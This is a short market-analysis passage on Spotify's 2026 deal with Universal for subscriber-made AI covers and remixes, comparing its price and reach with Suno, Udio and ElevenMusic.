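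In May 2026, Spotify announced a deal with Universal that will let Spotify subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by some of the label's artists. Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026) described the deal as a way for Spotify to compete with Suno and Udio. If the feature launches in early 2027 at the reported $4 to $5 a month, it will cost about half as much as ElevenMusic Pro.

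Spotify's main advantage is that its customers already pay for music and keep their playlists there. According to Contrary Research, people held 752 million paid music streaming subscriptions worldwide across all services in 2024. Suno has 2 million subscribers, equal to about 0.27% of that total. If even a small share of Spotify's subscribers bought the remix tool, the tool could quickly have more paying users than any song generator.

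The tool would compete with only part of what ElevenMusic does, because it changes existing songs and doesn't create new ones.

The remix platform that ElevenLabs is building with Universal will be a closer competitor. Universal is supplying both ElevenLabs and Spotify, which has the larger audience.
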